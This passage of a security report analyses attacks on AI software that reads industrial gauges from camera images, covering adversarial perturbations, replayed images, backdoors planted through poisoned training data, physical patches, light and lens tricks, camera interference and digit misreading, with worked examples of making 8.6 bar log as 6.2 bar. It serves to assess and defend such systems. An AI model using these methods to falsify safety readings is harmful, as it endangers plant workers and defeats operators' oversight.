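Human pose estimation is closer to gauge reading because the model locates wrists, knees and other joints in a photograph, much as some gauge readers locate the needle tip and the ends of the scale. Shah and colleagues attacked several pose estimation models with limits ε from 0.25 to 32. Their score allowed for some error, counting a joint as correct if the model placed it within half a head's size of its true position.

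A single step at ε = 8 did surprisingly little damage, and the least affected model kept about 75% of its original score. After ten steps it kept about 20%, and after 100 steps the scores fell below 5%. Shah and colleagues cite a rule from earlier research that ten steps are enough to defeat an image classifier completely at this limit. Pose models are more robust than that, but an attacker who has the model can still break them by using more steps.

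For the targeted attacks, the team chose a pose in which no joint was close to its real position and tried to make the model output it. One step wasn't enough, but with 100 small steps at ε = 8, the models placed about 90% of the joints where the team wanted them. The targeted results matter more for gauges than the untargeted ones, because hiding a high pressure means moving the predicted needle tip to a particular part of the dial.

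A person is seven or eight heads tall, so half a head is about 7% of the figure's height. As a rough comparison, an attacker who could place the needle tip within 7% of the dial's diameter of the intended spot would get within about 0.3 bar of the intended reading on the example gauge, which is close enough to make 8.6 bar look safe. But a needle is a thin, straight line that turns about a fixed point, so it could be easier or harder to displace than a wrist.

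Pose models that produce a heatmap, which shows how likely a joint is to be at each point in the picture, resisted the attacks notably better than the model that predicted coordinates directly. *Vector Detection Network* maps needle tips in a similar way, so its network may resist attack better than one that predicts an angle directly, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

Shah and colleagues also produced universal perturbations, single patterns that work on almost any picture. At ε = 16, these cut the models' scores on new pictures to an average of 9.9% of the original. When the team magnified the patterns, most showed faint limbs and heads scattered across the picture, and the models often output nearly the same false pose for different people. By analogy, a universal pattern for a gauge might consist of faint needles and hold the reading near one value. Patterns made for one pose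 model lowered other models' scores by 30–40% on average, so an attacker with a stand-in model would do some damage, but much less than one with the real model.

*A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition Models* (Mroczek and Kepski, 2026) describes an attacker who has neither the model nor a stand-in and sees only the joint positions the model returns for each video frame. The attack adds strong noise to the frame, tries 30 random variations, keeps the one that disturbs the pose most, and repeats this for 15 rounds. It keeps the noise small, changing no pixel by more than 10 levels, and reuses it as the starting point for the next frame. The attack can take up to 902 queries per frame.

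The attack lowered the average similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match, by between 0.080 and 0.149 on four models. On one of them, ResNet-50, the drop was 0.132, three times the 0.044 caused by random noise with the same limit and number of queries. The damage is modest compared with the white-box results, and the attacker can't choose the false pose.

Much of the damage also came from the step that finds the person. When Mroczek and Kepski gave ResNet-50 the correct box around the person, the drop shrank from 0.132 to 0.041. If an attack on a gauge reader worked the same way, it would often produce a missing reading, which is easier to notice than a false one. The noise may also be noticeable, since the altered frames scored only about 0.7 on a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical.

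The number of queries would be an obstacle in a plant. With a camera that takes one picture a minute, 902 queries would take about 15 hours, and the plant's data historian could record many odd readings in that time. An attacker with a private copy of the software could avoid this, but might then be able to extract the model and use the stronger white-box methods instead.

### Replacing the picture instead

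Most attackers who can alter an image have good reason not to bother with subtle perturbations, because they can usually replace the whole image. If they can write to the historian, the database that stores the readings, they don't need an image. The table compares the options when the true pressure is 8.6 bar and the attacker wants the log to show 6.2 bar.

| What the attacker does | Needle in the stored picture | What could reveal it |
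|---|---|---|
| Changes the logged number | 8.6 | Comparing the picture with the log |
| Adds a subtle perturbation | 8.6 | Comparing the picture with the log |
| Replays an old picture | 6.2 | A second measurement, or details that don't fit the time |
| Redraws the needle | 6.2 | A second measurement, or traces of editing |

Perturbing the image to mislead the model takes the most skill, yet it leaves the same contradiction in the records as changing the reported number, because the saved image shows one reading and the log shows another. Replaying an old image requires no knowledge of the model, and it fools both the software and an engineer who looks at the image.

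The best-known precedent for replay is Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010 after damaging uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Ralph Langner, a control-system security specialist who analysed the code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then played them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The operators' screens therefore showed a healthy process. Stuxnet replayed numbers, not images, and no AI model was involved. At a plant that reads its gauges by camera, an attacker could also replay the camera's images.

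Replayed pictures are easier to detect than replayed numbers because a picture shows more than the reading. Shadows move, people walk past, and a clock or a neighbouring gauge may be in view. If one camera covers several gauges, a transmitter on any one of those lines could expose the replay by disagreeing with the picture. In billing, a customer who resubmits last month's photograph is claiming to have used no electricity. A digital signature added by the camera can expose replaced and perturbed pictures equally well, so it gives an attacker no reason to prefer perturbation.

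Deniability is a better reason to use a perturbation. An investigator who finds a clear picture of 8.6 bar logged as 6.2 may blame the software, which makes mistakes anyway, whereas finding last week's picture filed under today's date would reveal the tampering. A perturbation also leaves the rest of the scene live, which helps if guards watch the same video and would notice a colleague vanishing from it. Redrawing the needle has that advantage too, but the forged needle has to look right in every frame, whereas a universal pattern stays the same. Attackers who can't reach the files can use the same gradient calculations to produce patterns to print and put in front of the camera.

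### Hidden triggers in the model

An attacker can also interfere with the model before the plant installs it, and may then never need access to the plant's network. One way is data poisoning, in which the attacker slips altered examples into the training data to plant a hidden trigger like the one in BadNets. Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, define such a backdoor for models that predict numbers:

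f(x) = y and f(A(x)) = y_T

A(x) is the picture with the trigger added, y is the correct value, and y_T is the value the attacker wants. The attack error, used instead of a success rate, is the average distance between the model's output and y_T. If the attacker wants 6.2 bar and the model returns 6.0 and 6.5 bar for two pictures, the attack error is 0.25 bar.

The closest example to a backdoor in a needle reader comes from gaze estimation, in which a model predicts the direction of a person's eyes, as angles, from an image of their face. In *SecureGaze*, Du, Jia and Liu (2025) trained a model on photographs to which they had digitally added a white square and which they had labelled as looking straight ahead. Four volunteers then watched a red square jump between the corners of a monitor. When they wore a piece of white tape on their faces, the model's output was on average between 1.0 and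 1.7 degrees from straight ahead. Without the tape, the output followed their eyes to the corners, between 9.8 and 18.9 degrees away.

Two degrees on the example gauge equals 0.07 bar, so a backdoor of similar precision would give the attacker almost exactly the chosen reading. The demonstration also shows that a trigger added digitally to training images can work as a real object in front of a camera. But because this kind of backdoor always gives the same answer, a reading of 6.2 bar whenever the trigger is in view would look normal only if the pressure were steady. If the pressure kept changing, it would look like a stuck needle.

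Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, planted a trigger in models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Their attacker has no access to the model and can only add demonstrations to its training data. The added demonstrations made up 10% of the total, or about 56 for every 500 normal ones. In each, the scene contained a box with a toxic warning label, and the robot arm ignored its instruction, picked up the box and put it down on the right.

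After training, the model π0 did that in 97.0% of trials with the box in view, and OpenVLA did so in 58.4%. With no box in view, both models did their normal tasks about as well as before. All of these trials were in simulation, but *AttackVLA* (2025) provides a framework for testing such attacks on physical robots as well. Poisoning less than 10% of the data may also be enough, since *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) claims a working backdoor with only 1% poisoned.

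To poison a gauge reader, an attacker would have to get altered pictures into the right training set. That would be easiest where the pictures come from the internet, as they did for *Vector Detection Network*. Poisoning 10% of the training pictures for the ETH team's gauge detector would take only about 200 pictures, but it would mainly affect whether the software finds the gauge. To control the value the software reports, the attacker would have to poison the network that marks the needle or estimates its angle. If the training pictures are computer-generated, as Leon-Alcazar and colleagues' were, the attacker would need access to the generator or its output.

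The trigger would also have to survive the software's processing. Many gauge-reading programs crop the picture to the dial, which could remove an object beside the gauge before the image reaches the poisoned network. *BEAT*, a study of backdoors in agents built on vision-language models, points out that objects are difficult to use as triggers because they look so different from different angles and in different light. That problem would be smaller with a fixed camera than with an inspection robot. Unless the trigger appears by itself, somebody also has to bring it into view at the right moment. No published experiment has combined these conditions for a gauge.

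A buyer can check a model for backdoors, but methods designed for classifiers don't transfer well to models whose output can be any number. These methods typically take each category in turn and look for a small change that pushes every picture into it, which would work for a gauge reader with 360 categories but not for one with a continuous output. Du and colleagues instead search for a small change that makes the model give nearly the same output for every picture, whatever that output is. The change needed is much smaller in a backdoored model than in a clean one. Their method was correct for 92.5% of models on one gaze dataset and 94.5% on another, and most of its errors were false alarms about clean models. When an attacker who knew the method trained a model to evade it, detection accuracy dropped to 67.5%, but the backdoor also became much less precise.

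A simpler precaution is to train the model further on pictures from a trusted source. In the 2024 study, Du and colleagues did this to a gaze model that was wrong by an average of 15.9 degrees when the trigger was present. Further training on clean pictures reduced the error to 4.3 degrees, and their specialised method reduced it to 3.3. They used a tenth of the dataset, or about 4,500 pictures, which is more than many plants will have. They tried only one kind of backdoor in this comparison. An error of 4.3 degrees would still be 0.16 bar on the example gauge.

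## Altering the instrument, its surroundings or the light

An attacker who can't access the image files or the model may still be able to reach the gauge. A sticker on the dial, a lamp beside it or a smear on the lens cover changes what the camera records. Network security doesn't prevent this, and a digital signature from the camera would only prove that the camera took the misleading picture. But these attacks are harder to get right than edits to a stored file, because the attacker doesn't control the value of each pixel.

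### Why a printed pattern often fails

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern, confined to one area, that an attacker optimises to mislead a model. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) explains why physical patterns are difficult to make. The pattern changes size and shape in the picture when the camera moves, and the light changes too. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and a camera may not register very faint differences, so a perturbation of a few brightness levels could disappear. The pattern also has to fit on the object, whereas a digital perturbation can use the whole picture. Even slight blur from poor focus averages neighbouring pixels and removes fine detail.

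In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh tested how a patch's angle, size and distance from objects change its effect. They put a patch printed on ordinary paper in a room with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket and a few other objects, to stop YOLOv3, an object detector, from finding any of them. The patch still worked when they tilted it by up to about 40 degrees, but not when they turned it more than 20 degrees in its own plane, like a steering wheel. It had far more effect at 30% of the picture's width than at 12%, and hardly any on objects more than about 400 pixels away.

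The most surprising results involved lighting. With the camera's exposure fixed, a bright lamp overexposed the picture, and the detector worked as well as it would have without the patch. When the team brightened the picture on a computer instead, the patch kept working. Real and digital changes in colour also had different effects. The detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the patch hides more objects, was 0.40 under a real coloured lamp but 0.14 when the team recoloured the picture digitally to match. Anyone who tests a patch only on edited pictures, whether to attack a gauge reader or to assess one, could therefore greatly overestimate how well the patch works.

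### Averaging over many conditions

Attackers can prepare for some of this variation. The usual method, expectation over transformation, looks for a pattern that works well on average across many simulated conditions. For the example gauge, with the needle at 8.6 bar and a wanted reading of 6.2, the objective is:

minimise over p:  E₍ₓ,ₜ₎ [ L( f(A(x, p, t)), v\* ) ]

Here p is the pattern, x is a picture of the gauge, and t is a random set of conditions, such as distance, angle, brightness and blur. A(x, p, t) is the picture the camera would take under those conditions with the pattern in the scene. The gauge reader f, the loss L and the wanted reading v\* are the same as for stored pictures, and E is the average over all the pictures and conditions.

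The computer estimates that average from a small random batch of pictures, because nobody can calculate it exactly. It adds the current pattern to each picture, takes a small gradient step to lower the average loss, and repeats this with a new batch. Wiyatno and Xu used 20 scenes per batch and 1,000 rounds in *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking* (2019).

An attacker who wants to hide an alarm cares about the worst viewpoint, but the method minimizes the average loss across viewpoints. Suppose the attacker wants a gauge to read 6.2 bar, the alarm limit is 8 bar, and the loss is the distance from 6.2. One pattern gives readings of 6.2, 8.6 and 8.6 bar from three viewpoints, for an average loss of 1.6. A second gives 7.2 bar from all three, for an average loss of 1.0. The second pattern is also better for the attacker, because every reading stays below the limit.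 But a third pattern that gives 6.2, 6.2 and 8.6 bar has an average loss of 0.8, so minimizing the average would select it over the second, even though it sets off the alarm from one viewpoint in three.

Eykholt and colleagues added terms for the practical constraints:

minimise over δ:  λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E [ J( f(x + T(M·δ)), y\* ) ]

δ is the perturbation, and the mask M confines it to chosen areas of the object. The first term penalises large changes, with λ setting how heavily. NPS, the non-printability score, grows when the pattern uses colours that the printer can't produce. J is the loss for the target answer y\*, and T moves, shrinks or turns the pattern along with the object. The pictures x included real photographs taken at different distances and angles as well as computer-altered ones, because the team expected simulation alone to miss some physical effects.

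### The stop-sign stickers

Their best-known test used this method to design black and white stickers that would make the model read a real stop sign as a US 45 mph speed limit sign. In the laboratory, the stickers worked in 100% of images, taken from a set of fixed distances and angles. The team then mounted a phone in a car and filmed the sign while driving towards it at up to 20 mph from about 250 feet away. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames checked, which were every tenth frame, while the model recognised a sign without stickers in every frame checked. Stickers arranged to look like graffiti succeeded in only 66.7% of laboratory images. Against a second model, the team's stickers succeeded in 80% of laboratory images and 87.5% of frames filmed from the car.

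A car passes the sign in seconds, but a gauge reader may photograph the same dial all day. If each picture had an independent 84.8% chance of fooling the software, ten in a row would all fool it only 19% of the time. The failures probably aren't independent, because they depend on the viewpoint and the light, which change much less for a fixed camera than for a moving car. A patch might therefore work for hours and then fail when the sun moves. Occasional failures would matter less to the attacker if the plant waited for several high readings before sounding an alarm.

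The headline figures also depend on careful cropping, which the team did by hand for every picture of the sign. With partly random crops, the average targeted success rate fell to 70% for the first model and 60% for the second. Gauge-reading systems crop automatically, and their crops vary, so these lower figures are probably the fairer comparison.

A stop sign is also much bigger than most gauges, but Eykholt and colleagues tested smaller objects too, using a general image classifier and a closer camera. A sticker on a microwave oven made the model call it a phone in 90% of pictures. With a sticker on a coffee mug 11 centimetres tall, about the size of a common pressure gauge, the model was wrong in every picture and gave the attacker's chosen answer, "cash machine", in 71.4% of them. Stickers can therefore work on small objects, at least at short range and when the attacker has the model.

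### Moving a predicted position

A false needle position is a different kind of error from a misread sign. Two experiments on other tasks come closer to it.

In *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm* (2022), Jia, Poskitt and colleagues attacked an industrial arm that takes a card from a person's hand. A camera on the gripper films the card, a detector locates the card's centre, and the gripper closes once that position has been steady for two seconds. The team stuck a printed patch to the card, aiming to make the arm grip the person's hand instead. They knew the detector's design and parameters.

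The attack had to lower the detector's confidence that the card was a card and, at the same time, raise its confidence that the hand was a card. The team trained the patch on only 50 pictures, varying the patch's position and size, and compared scans of the printed patch with the original to correct for colour errors. They fixed the false location in advance because a location that jittered would not have passed the two-second check.

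In 20 physical trials meant only to cause an error, the attack succeeded 18 times. In another 20 where the target was the hand, it succeeded five times, though in the other 15 the gripper still closed somewhere other than on the card. Making a gauge reader fail would therefore be much easier than making it give a particular false reading. The two-second rule is also a reminder that smoothing doesn't stop a patch that causes a steady error, and a printed patch on a gauge would be in every picture.

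Jia and colleagues' physical trials are better evidence than their tests on stored pictures, because in the physical trials the wrong position had a visible consequence. They report that the untargeted patch succeeded on all 30 stored pictures, but they counted any movement of the predicted centre as a success, and the smallest was half a pixel in a picture 2,000 pixels wide. The average movement was 445 pixels, but that includes cases in which the detector found no card and returned the corner of the picture as its location. On a gauge, these outcomes would range from a negligible error to a missing reading.

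Wiyatno and Xu attacked a tracker, a model that follows a person by predicting the corners of a box around them in each new video frame. This is regression, like predicting a needle angle. They used only simulated scenes to design colourful posters that would make the box stay on the poster when the person walked past. They then displayed the posters on a 50-inch television and filmed people with a drone's camera.

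The tracker locked onto the poster in 57 of 80 runs when the drone was still, but in only 6 of 18 when the drone used the tracker's output to follow the person. The moving drone's momentum often carried it far enough for the tracker to find the person again. Wiyatno and Xu also blame motion blur, uneven light and shiny reflections, which their simulation did not include. They had corrected for the colours of the light and the screen before the tests, so the conditions favoured the attack.

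In their simulations, more variety in the background or in the person's appearance also made little difference to how easy the attack was to produce, but wider ranges of lighting or camera position required more rounds of optimisation. Fixing the person at the centre of the poster made the attack stronger and quicker to produce. The attack failed when they halved the size of the 2.6-metre-wide poster.

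Most attacks that tried to force one exact box were slower and weaker than attacks that simply maximised the error. The best results came from aiming for a smaller box without specifying its exact position. An attacker who wants to hide an alarm also doesn't need to force one exact reading. The arm's low targeted success rate may therefore make this kind of attack on a gauge look harder than it is, but that would need testing.

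### Reflections, shadows and dirty lenses

Light has an advantage over a sticker because the attacker can switch it off and leave nothing behind. *Adversarial Catoptric Light* (Hu and Shi, 2022) uses a patch of light that resembles a reflection from a shiny surface. The attacker needs no access to the model's parameters. A search program tries different positions and colours and keeps those that most reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. The equipment cost less than $20.

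In simulations on 1,000 photographs of everyday objects and scenes, triangles of light chosen this way fooled the model 70.3% of the time on average across a range of brightness levels, compared with 61.9% for randomly chosen triangles. For other shapes, the gap between chosen and random light was at most 11 percentage points. Most of the effect therefore came from simply having a bright shape in the picture. Hu and Shi also report 83.5% success in physical tests. That figure is identical to one of their simulated averages, so a replication would be useful.

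Because the gap is small, a lamp that happens to be badly placed in a plant could do nearly as much harm as one an attacker has positioned carefully. Shielding a gauge from stray light would help against both. But these tests counted any wrong answer as a success, and random light is much less likely to produce the particular false reading an attacker wants.

Shadows darken part of the scene. That could matter for a gauge with a black needle on a white face, because the shadow of a thin object looks rather like a needle. A lamp can wash out the real needle but can't draw a dark one. Shadows need fairly strong light, and Hu and Shi point out that the attacker has to hold the cardboard that casts the shadow close to the target, which looks suspicious, though an accidental shadow from a pipe or cable would not.

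Attackers can also alter what is in front of the lens without touching the gauge. The scratch in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* is one example, and water is another. In *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) sprayed drops on a sheet of glass, without optimising them, and moved the glass around between a camera and a computer screen showing a series of pictures. Within five seconds, the model misread at least one video frame for 92% of pictures of everyday objects. The figure was 54% for Chinese road signs and 59% for German ones.

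At a typical 30 frames a second, five seconds of video gives 150 chances to find an error, so these numbers don't mean the model misread most frames. A gauge reader that took one picture would be wrong much less often. But drops on a fixed lens cover don't move as the glass did, so a bad arrangement could spoil every picture until the water dried. An attacker would need to see the readings to know whether a spray had worked. The objects in the misread frames remained complete and clear to a person, so someone who checked the stored picture could still read the value. Retraining the models on computer-generated drops lowered the three figures to 69%, 27% and 37%.

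### Patterns that look like wear

Most of these attacks look odd to anyone who notices them. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by making the perturbation look like ordinary damage. They trained an image generator on about 4,500 pictures of clean and damaged road signs to add realistic cracks, rust, peeling paint and dirt. A search program, guided only by the sign-reading model's confidence scores, then varied the damage until the model gave a wrong answer.

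The table gives average success rates on stored pictures for eight models, alongside the team's own tests of three optical attacks. Thirty-two people also rated how realistic the pictures looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and they gave real signs 4.17.

| Attack | Success, first dataset | Success, second dataset | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wear | 91.4% | 93.3% | 3.66 |
| Reflected light | 86.5% | 85.4% | Not rated |
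| Shadow | 81.4% | 73.5% | 1.66 |
| Laser beam | 70.1% | 59.7% | 2.17 |

All of these attacks were untargeted, and the attacker could test pictures on the model as often as the search required. Simulated wear succeeded much less often without that access. When the team designed the wear for one model and tried it on the others, average success rates were 45% to 64% on the first dataset and 28% to 41% on the second. An attacker who had only a stand-in for a plant's gauge reader would face the same limitation.

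The physical evidence is limited. Irshad and colleagues printed a 50 speed-limit sign with simulated damage, photographed it indoors and outdoors, and showed examples in which the model misread it, but they gave no success rate. Somebody has to print or paint the perturbation, because real damage won't form the pattern an attacker has calculated. They nevertheless describe it as emerging gradually, as real damage does. On a gauge, an attacker would have to replace the dial face or put a film over the glass. Anyone who can replace the face can print false numbers on it instead of an adversarial pattern.

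### Interference with the camera itself

Some attacks disrupt the camera's electronics, so they need no visible change to the gauge or the lens. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of interfering with the cameras of a robot arm that had to pick up a block and place it elsewhere. The arm ran in turn on π0, OpenVLA and two related models.

Two of the six dazzled the camera with a laser or projected a false image into the scene. Another exploited the way most digital cameras record a picture, one row of pixels at a time. If a laser flickers during the recording, only some rows record the light, which leaves coloured stripes across the picture.

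Radio-frequency interference can corrupt the data on its way from the image sensor to the processor. If some rows go missing, the processor decodes the colours of the following rows wrongly. In more serious cases, it joins parts of two frames into one. Ultrasound can shake the motion sensor in a camera with image stabilisation, so the camera corrects for a movement that didn't happen and blurs the picture.

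Together, the four models completed 33 of 40 real trials without interference and 12 of 240 under the six camera attacks. Dazzling the camera and joining frames made every trial fail, while π0 still completed 6 of 10 with the colour errors. The attackers needed no knowledge of the models.

Lu and colleagues consider these results a good match for their earlier simulations, but for some models the real attacks were much more effective. In simulation, π0 completed between 77% and 98% of its tasks under the strongest false projection. With a real projector, it completed one of ten trials. Part of the gap may be because the simulated and real tasks differed and the team had retrained the models on only an hour of real demonstrations. Schack and her colleagues found the opposite, that attacks worked better on a computer than in a room. A plant shouldn't assume that a simulated test overstates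 the risk, or by how much.

The robot study measured whether the arm finished its task, so it can't show whether interference could produce a chosen false reading. On a gauge, a dazzled or heavily striped picture would most likely produce no value or an absurd one. The joined frames could be more dangerous, because they keep parts of the dial clear but shift them relative to each other. If the join ran across the dial, part of the needle could appear at a new angle to the scale. Nobody has tested whether a gauge reader would reject such a picture.

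### What carries over to a dial

None of these experiments used a gauge, meter or other dial, so the points that follow are inferred from the other tasks. Several features of a gauge could both help and hinder an attacker.

| Feature | Help to an attacker | Obstacle to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | The pattern has to work from only one viewpoint | Staff can compare today's picture with yesterday's |
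| Robot that returns to the same spot | The range of viewpoints is narrow | Its position varies a little, and movement can blur the picture |
| Glass cover | Anyone can mark or smear it without opening the gauge | Reflections can hide or distort a pattern |
| Small dial | A small sticker covers much of it | A pattern has few pixels, and may hide the scale |
| Thin needle | A shadow or scratch can look similar | The real needle stays in view |
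| Everyday dirt | Staff may ignore a strange smudge | Cleaning removes it |

The needle is probably the attacker's main difficulty. On a dial 100 millimetres across with a 40-millimetre needle, the tip would have to appear about 11 millimetres from its true place to change the reading from 8.6 bar to 8, and about 43 millimetres away to change it to 6.2. The real needle would still be there, so, as with the card and the hand, the attacker has to make the software ignore the real object and accept a false one. A patch that only made the software ignore the real needle would give no reading, which somebody might notice.

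The size of the dial in the picture matters more than its real size. If one camera covers many gauges, each dial may be only 300 pixels wide and the tip of its needle about 3. That leaves little room for a detailed pattern, and small patterns seem to work poorly, judging by the half-size poster and the 12% patch. Cropping partly makes up for this, because a sticker on the glass fills a much larger share of the cropped picture than of the original.

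The glass also sits slightly in front of the needle, so a mark on it shifts across the dial when the camera moves. If the gap is 10 millimetres and the robot stops at an angle 10 degrees different from last time, the mark shifts by about 2 millimetres. If the software mistook the mark for the needle tip, this would change the reading by about 0.1 bar at most, which is too little to correct a large error. In a second image taken from 45 degrees to one side, the mark would shift by 10 millimetres and the reading by up to about half a bar, so comparing the two views could expose the false mark.

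Changing light may protect a gauge better than a changing viewpoint. Glass reflects windows and lamps, whereas the tracking experiment assumed a matte surface with even light. A pattern that worked all morning could fail in the afternoon if sunlight overexposed it. A fixed camera reading a fixed gauge indoors, under lamps that never go off, would give an attacker almost the ideal conditions that these experiments had to simulate.

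Dirt could disguise an attack, but it may also have led developers to make the software more tolerant. Training a model on simulated dust and shadows, as Leon-Alcazar and colleagues did, should reduce ordinary errors, though it might not help against a smudge optimised to cause a misreading. Fresh dirt would also settle on a printed pattern and alter it. The published tests lasted only for a drive past a sign, a short video or a few movements of a robot, so it is unknown how long a pattern would keep working in a dusty plant.

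### False dials, blocked needles and photographs

Someone who can touch the gauge has simpler options that require no model, optimisation or special equipment, and these may fool people as well as the software.

The most direct alteration is a false dial face. Replacing a 0–10 bar face with one marked 0–6 would cause the same scale error as misread labels, turning 8.6 into about 5.2, but it would also mislead an engineer standing in front of the gauge. A gauge reader with a stored range would still report 8.6, and anyone who compared that reading with the printed scale would discover the change.

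An attacker could instead turn the original face, which would deceive even systems that store the gauge's range, provided that they measure the needle against the printed marks. Turning the face 27 degrees in the direction of rising pressure would lower every reading by 1 bar. The needle would then rest below the zero mark when the line was depressurised, so a routine zero check could catch the change. The false 0–6 face would pass that check. Either attack requires opening the gauge, which takes time and may break a seal.

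Blocking the needle works against every kind of gauge reader, because the software correctly reads a needle that is in the wrong place. A needle blocked at 7 bar can still move freely below that, so the readings look normal until the pressure passes 7 bar and the needle appears stuck. Covering the needle is cruder and should produce a missing reading, unless the software mistakes another line for the needle.

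The attacker could also hold or mount a photograph of the gauge in front of the camera. This is a physical version of replaying an old picture, and it requires no access to the network. Checking for depth, which can help face-recognition systems tell a real person from a photograph, would be much less useful here because a dial is nearly flat. The surroundings are harder to fake because the photograph has to line up with the pipes and walls around it. Anyone who walks past will also see the photograph, and the camera of an inspection robot that arrives from a slightly different direction may capture its edges.

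Compared with these methods, a patch seems like a lot of effort for an uncertain result. Its one advantage is that the instrument still works. An operator who reads the dial on site sees 8.6 bar and has no reason to suspect the gauge. If nobody compares that reading with the 6.2 in the log, the patch can stay in place.

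## Misreading digits on displays, screens and counters

Many instruments show their values as digits, on an electronic display or on the printed wheels of a mechanical counter. To read them, software has to recognise every digit and put the digits in the right order, but it doesn't have to find a needle or work out a scale. Misreading a single digit can cause a much larger error than a typical misreading of a needle.

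### Finding and reading the digits

*Water meter reading recognition method based on character attention mechanism* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical process for reading mechanical water meters. One neural network finds the strip of digits, and the software rotates the strip until it is level. A second network marks the likely centre of each digit so the software can cut the strip into one picture per digit. A third identifies the digit in each picture, and the software joins the results from left to right.

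This method read 97.6% of the digits correctly but only 88.6% of the complete readings, which is what independent errors on a five-digit counter would produce (0.976⁵). When the team cut the strip into equal parts instead, the figures fell to 88.8% and 81.6%. Independent errors at that rate would have made nearly half of the readings wrong, so the misread digits were probably concentrated in badly cut strips. A disturbance that affects the cutting could therefore cause several digits to be misread at once.

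Other systems read the whole strip as a sequence instead of cutting it up. Syahfahlevi, Sudianto and Sa'adah (2026), in *Enhancing Water Meter Digit Recognition Using YOLO-OCR*, used one model to find the strip and another to read it. Their best version read 50 of 55 six-digit meters correctly (90.9%, 95% confidence interval 83.3% to 98.5%). The reported character error rate works out to five errors in total, so each failed reading contained one error.

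The software also has to place the decimal point. Those water meters mark it with colour, using black digits for cubic metres and red ones for litres. On an electronic display, the point may be only a few pixels wide. If it never moves, an engineer can store its position and the unit in a file. But some multimeters change range automatically, which can move the point and switch the unit from volts to millivolts, so the software has to read both every time. The tool *CAD2DMD-SET* (2025) generates training pictures of digital measuring devices to make up for a shortage of suitable real pictures. Pictures of these devices on the internet often show a reading of zero, so they give a model few examples of other readings.

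Software can use a simpler method to read seven-segment displays, which form each digit from up to seven bars. The programming site PyImageSearch describes software that divides each digit into seven areas and counts the pixels in each to decide which bars are on. General OCR software can struggle with the gaps between the bars. MathWorks' *recognize seven segment digits using ocr* warns that its function may mistake one row of digits for several lines of text.

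Training on the right displays greatly improves accuracy. *Facilitating laboratory automation using a robot with a simple and inexpensive camera* compares two readers on 237 digits from the displays of five laboratory devices. Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program, got 44 right without special training. A detector trained on such displays got 235 right, but it also reported two digits that weren't there. An extra digit can do more harm than a wrong one, because it may move every digit to its left up a place.

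### Why losing one segment matters

The software calculates the value of a display as:

v = Σ dᵢ · 10^(pᵢ)

Misreading a digit d as d′ changes the value by (d′ − d) · 10^p, where p is the digit's place (0 for units, 1 for tens, −1 for tenths). A disturbance to a display therefore has no effect on the reading until it is strong enough to change a digit, and then the value jumps, whereas a small shift in the detected needle on a dial causes a small error.

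Suppose a display shows 88.0. If the second 8 loses its middle segment, the reading becomes 80.0. Losing the upper right segment instead gives 86.0, and losing the lower left gives 89.0. The same faults in the first 8 give 08.0, 68.0 and 98.0. Losing the decimal point turns 88.0 into 880, ten times the true value.

In their usual shapes, the digits from 0 to 9 use 49 segments altogether. Removing one segment produces another valid digit in only seven of the 49 cases:

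| Digit shown | Possible reading after losing one segment |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 6 or 9 |
| 9 | 3 or 5 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 |

In the other 42 cases, the remaining segments don't form a digit. Software that looks up the segment pattern in a table can then report a fault, but a neural network that always chooses one of ten digits will still return a digit.

Six of the seven changes lower the digit, so a lost segment is more likely to make a reading too low than too high. If the pressure gauge from the earlier example had a digital display, losing one segment could turn 8.6 bar into 6.6, a plausible reading well below the alarm limit of 8. On the dial, the software would have to misplace the needle by 54 degrees to make the same mistake. Glare that looks like an extra lit segment usually raises the digit.

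Lost segments don't explain every error. The laboratory detector confused a 0 with an 8, which differ by one segment, but it also confused a 2 with a 5. On a seven-segment display those two digits are mirror images and differ in four segments.

Some reading systems reject impossible values. The laboratory software stopped when a value was outside the device's limits, and the system in *Testing Optical Character Recognition of Home Blood Pressure Measurements, a Randomized Trial* rejected infeasible blood pressures and poor pictures. On an instrument with a range of 0 to 100, such a check would catch a false reading of 880 but not one of 80.0. The blood pressure system's 100% accuracy applied only to pictures of sufficient quality.

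### Flicker, stripes and half-turned wheels

*Human-AI Collaboration for Remote Sighted Assistance* discusses services in which a sighted helper guides a blind person over a video call. Helpers had trouble reading digital displays through the caller's camera, even though a person standing in front of the displays could have read them. The paper attributes this to uneven brightness and to mismatches between the camera's frame rate and the screen's refresh rate, and between the pixel grids of the two devices. The mismatched grids produce moiré, a pattern of false stripes.

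Flicker can remove whole digits from a camera's image. Many LED displays light their digits one after another, too quickly for people to notice. If a four-digit display lights each digit for 2.5 milliseconds, a full cycle takes 10 milliseconds. A camera with a 10-millisecond exposure records all four digits, while one with a 2.5-millisecond exposure records one digit, or parts of two. Cameras that set their exposure automatically shorten it in bright light, so a camera that reads a display correctly at night could miss digits during the day.

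On a mechanical counter, a wheel partway between two digits shows parts of both. Zhang and colleagues added ten categories for these positions, such as "between 1 and 2". What a position means depends on which wheel it is on. On the last wheel, a position between 1 and 2 means about 1.5. But a counter that seems to show 19 may stand at 9, because the tens wheel has started to turn towards 1 before the units wheel has reached 0. Syahfahlevi and colleagues attribute most of their errors to partly turned wheels, changes in lighting, and similar digits such as 6 and 8.

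These are all ordinary faults. Researchers have deliberately caused something similar in only two of the cases below, and neither test involved a numeric display.

| Cause | Effect on the picture | Deliberate use in tests |
|---|---|---|
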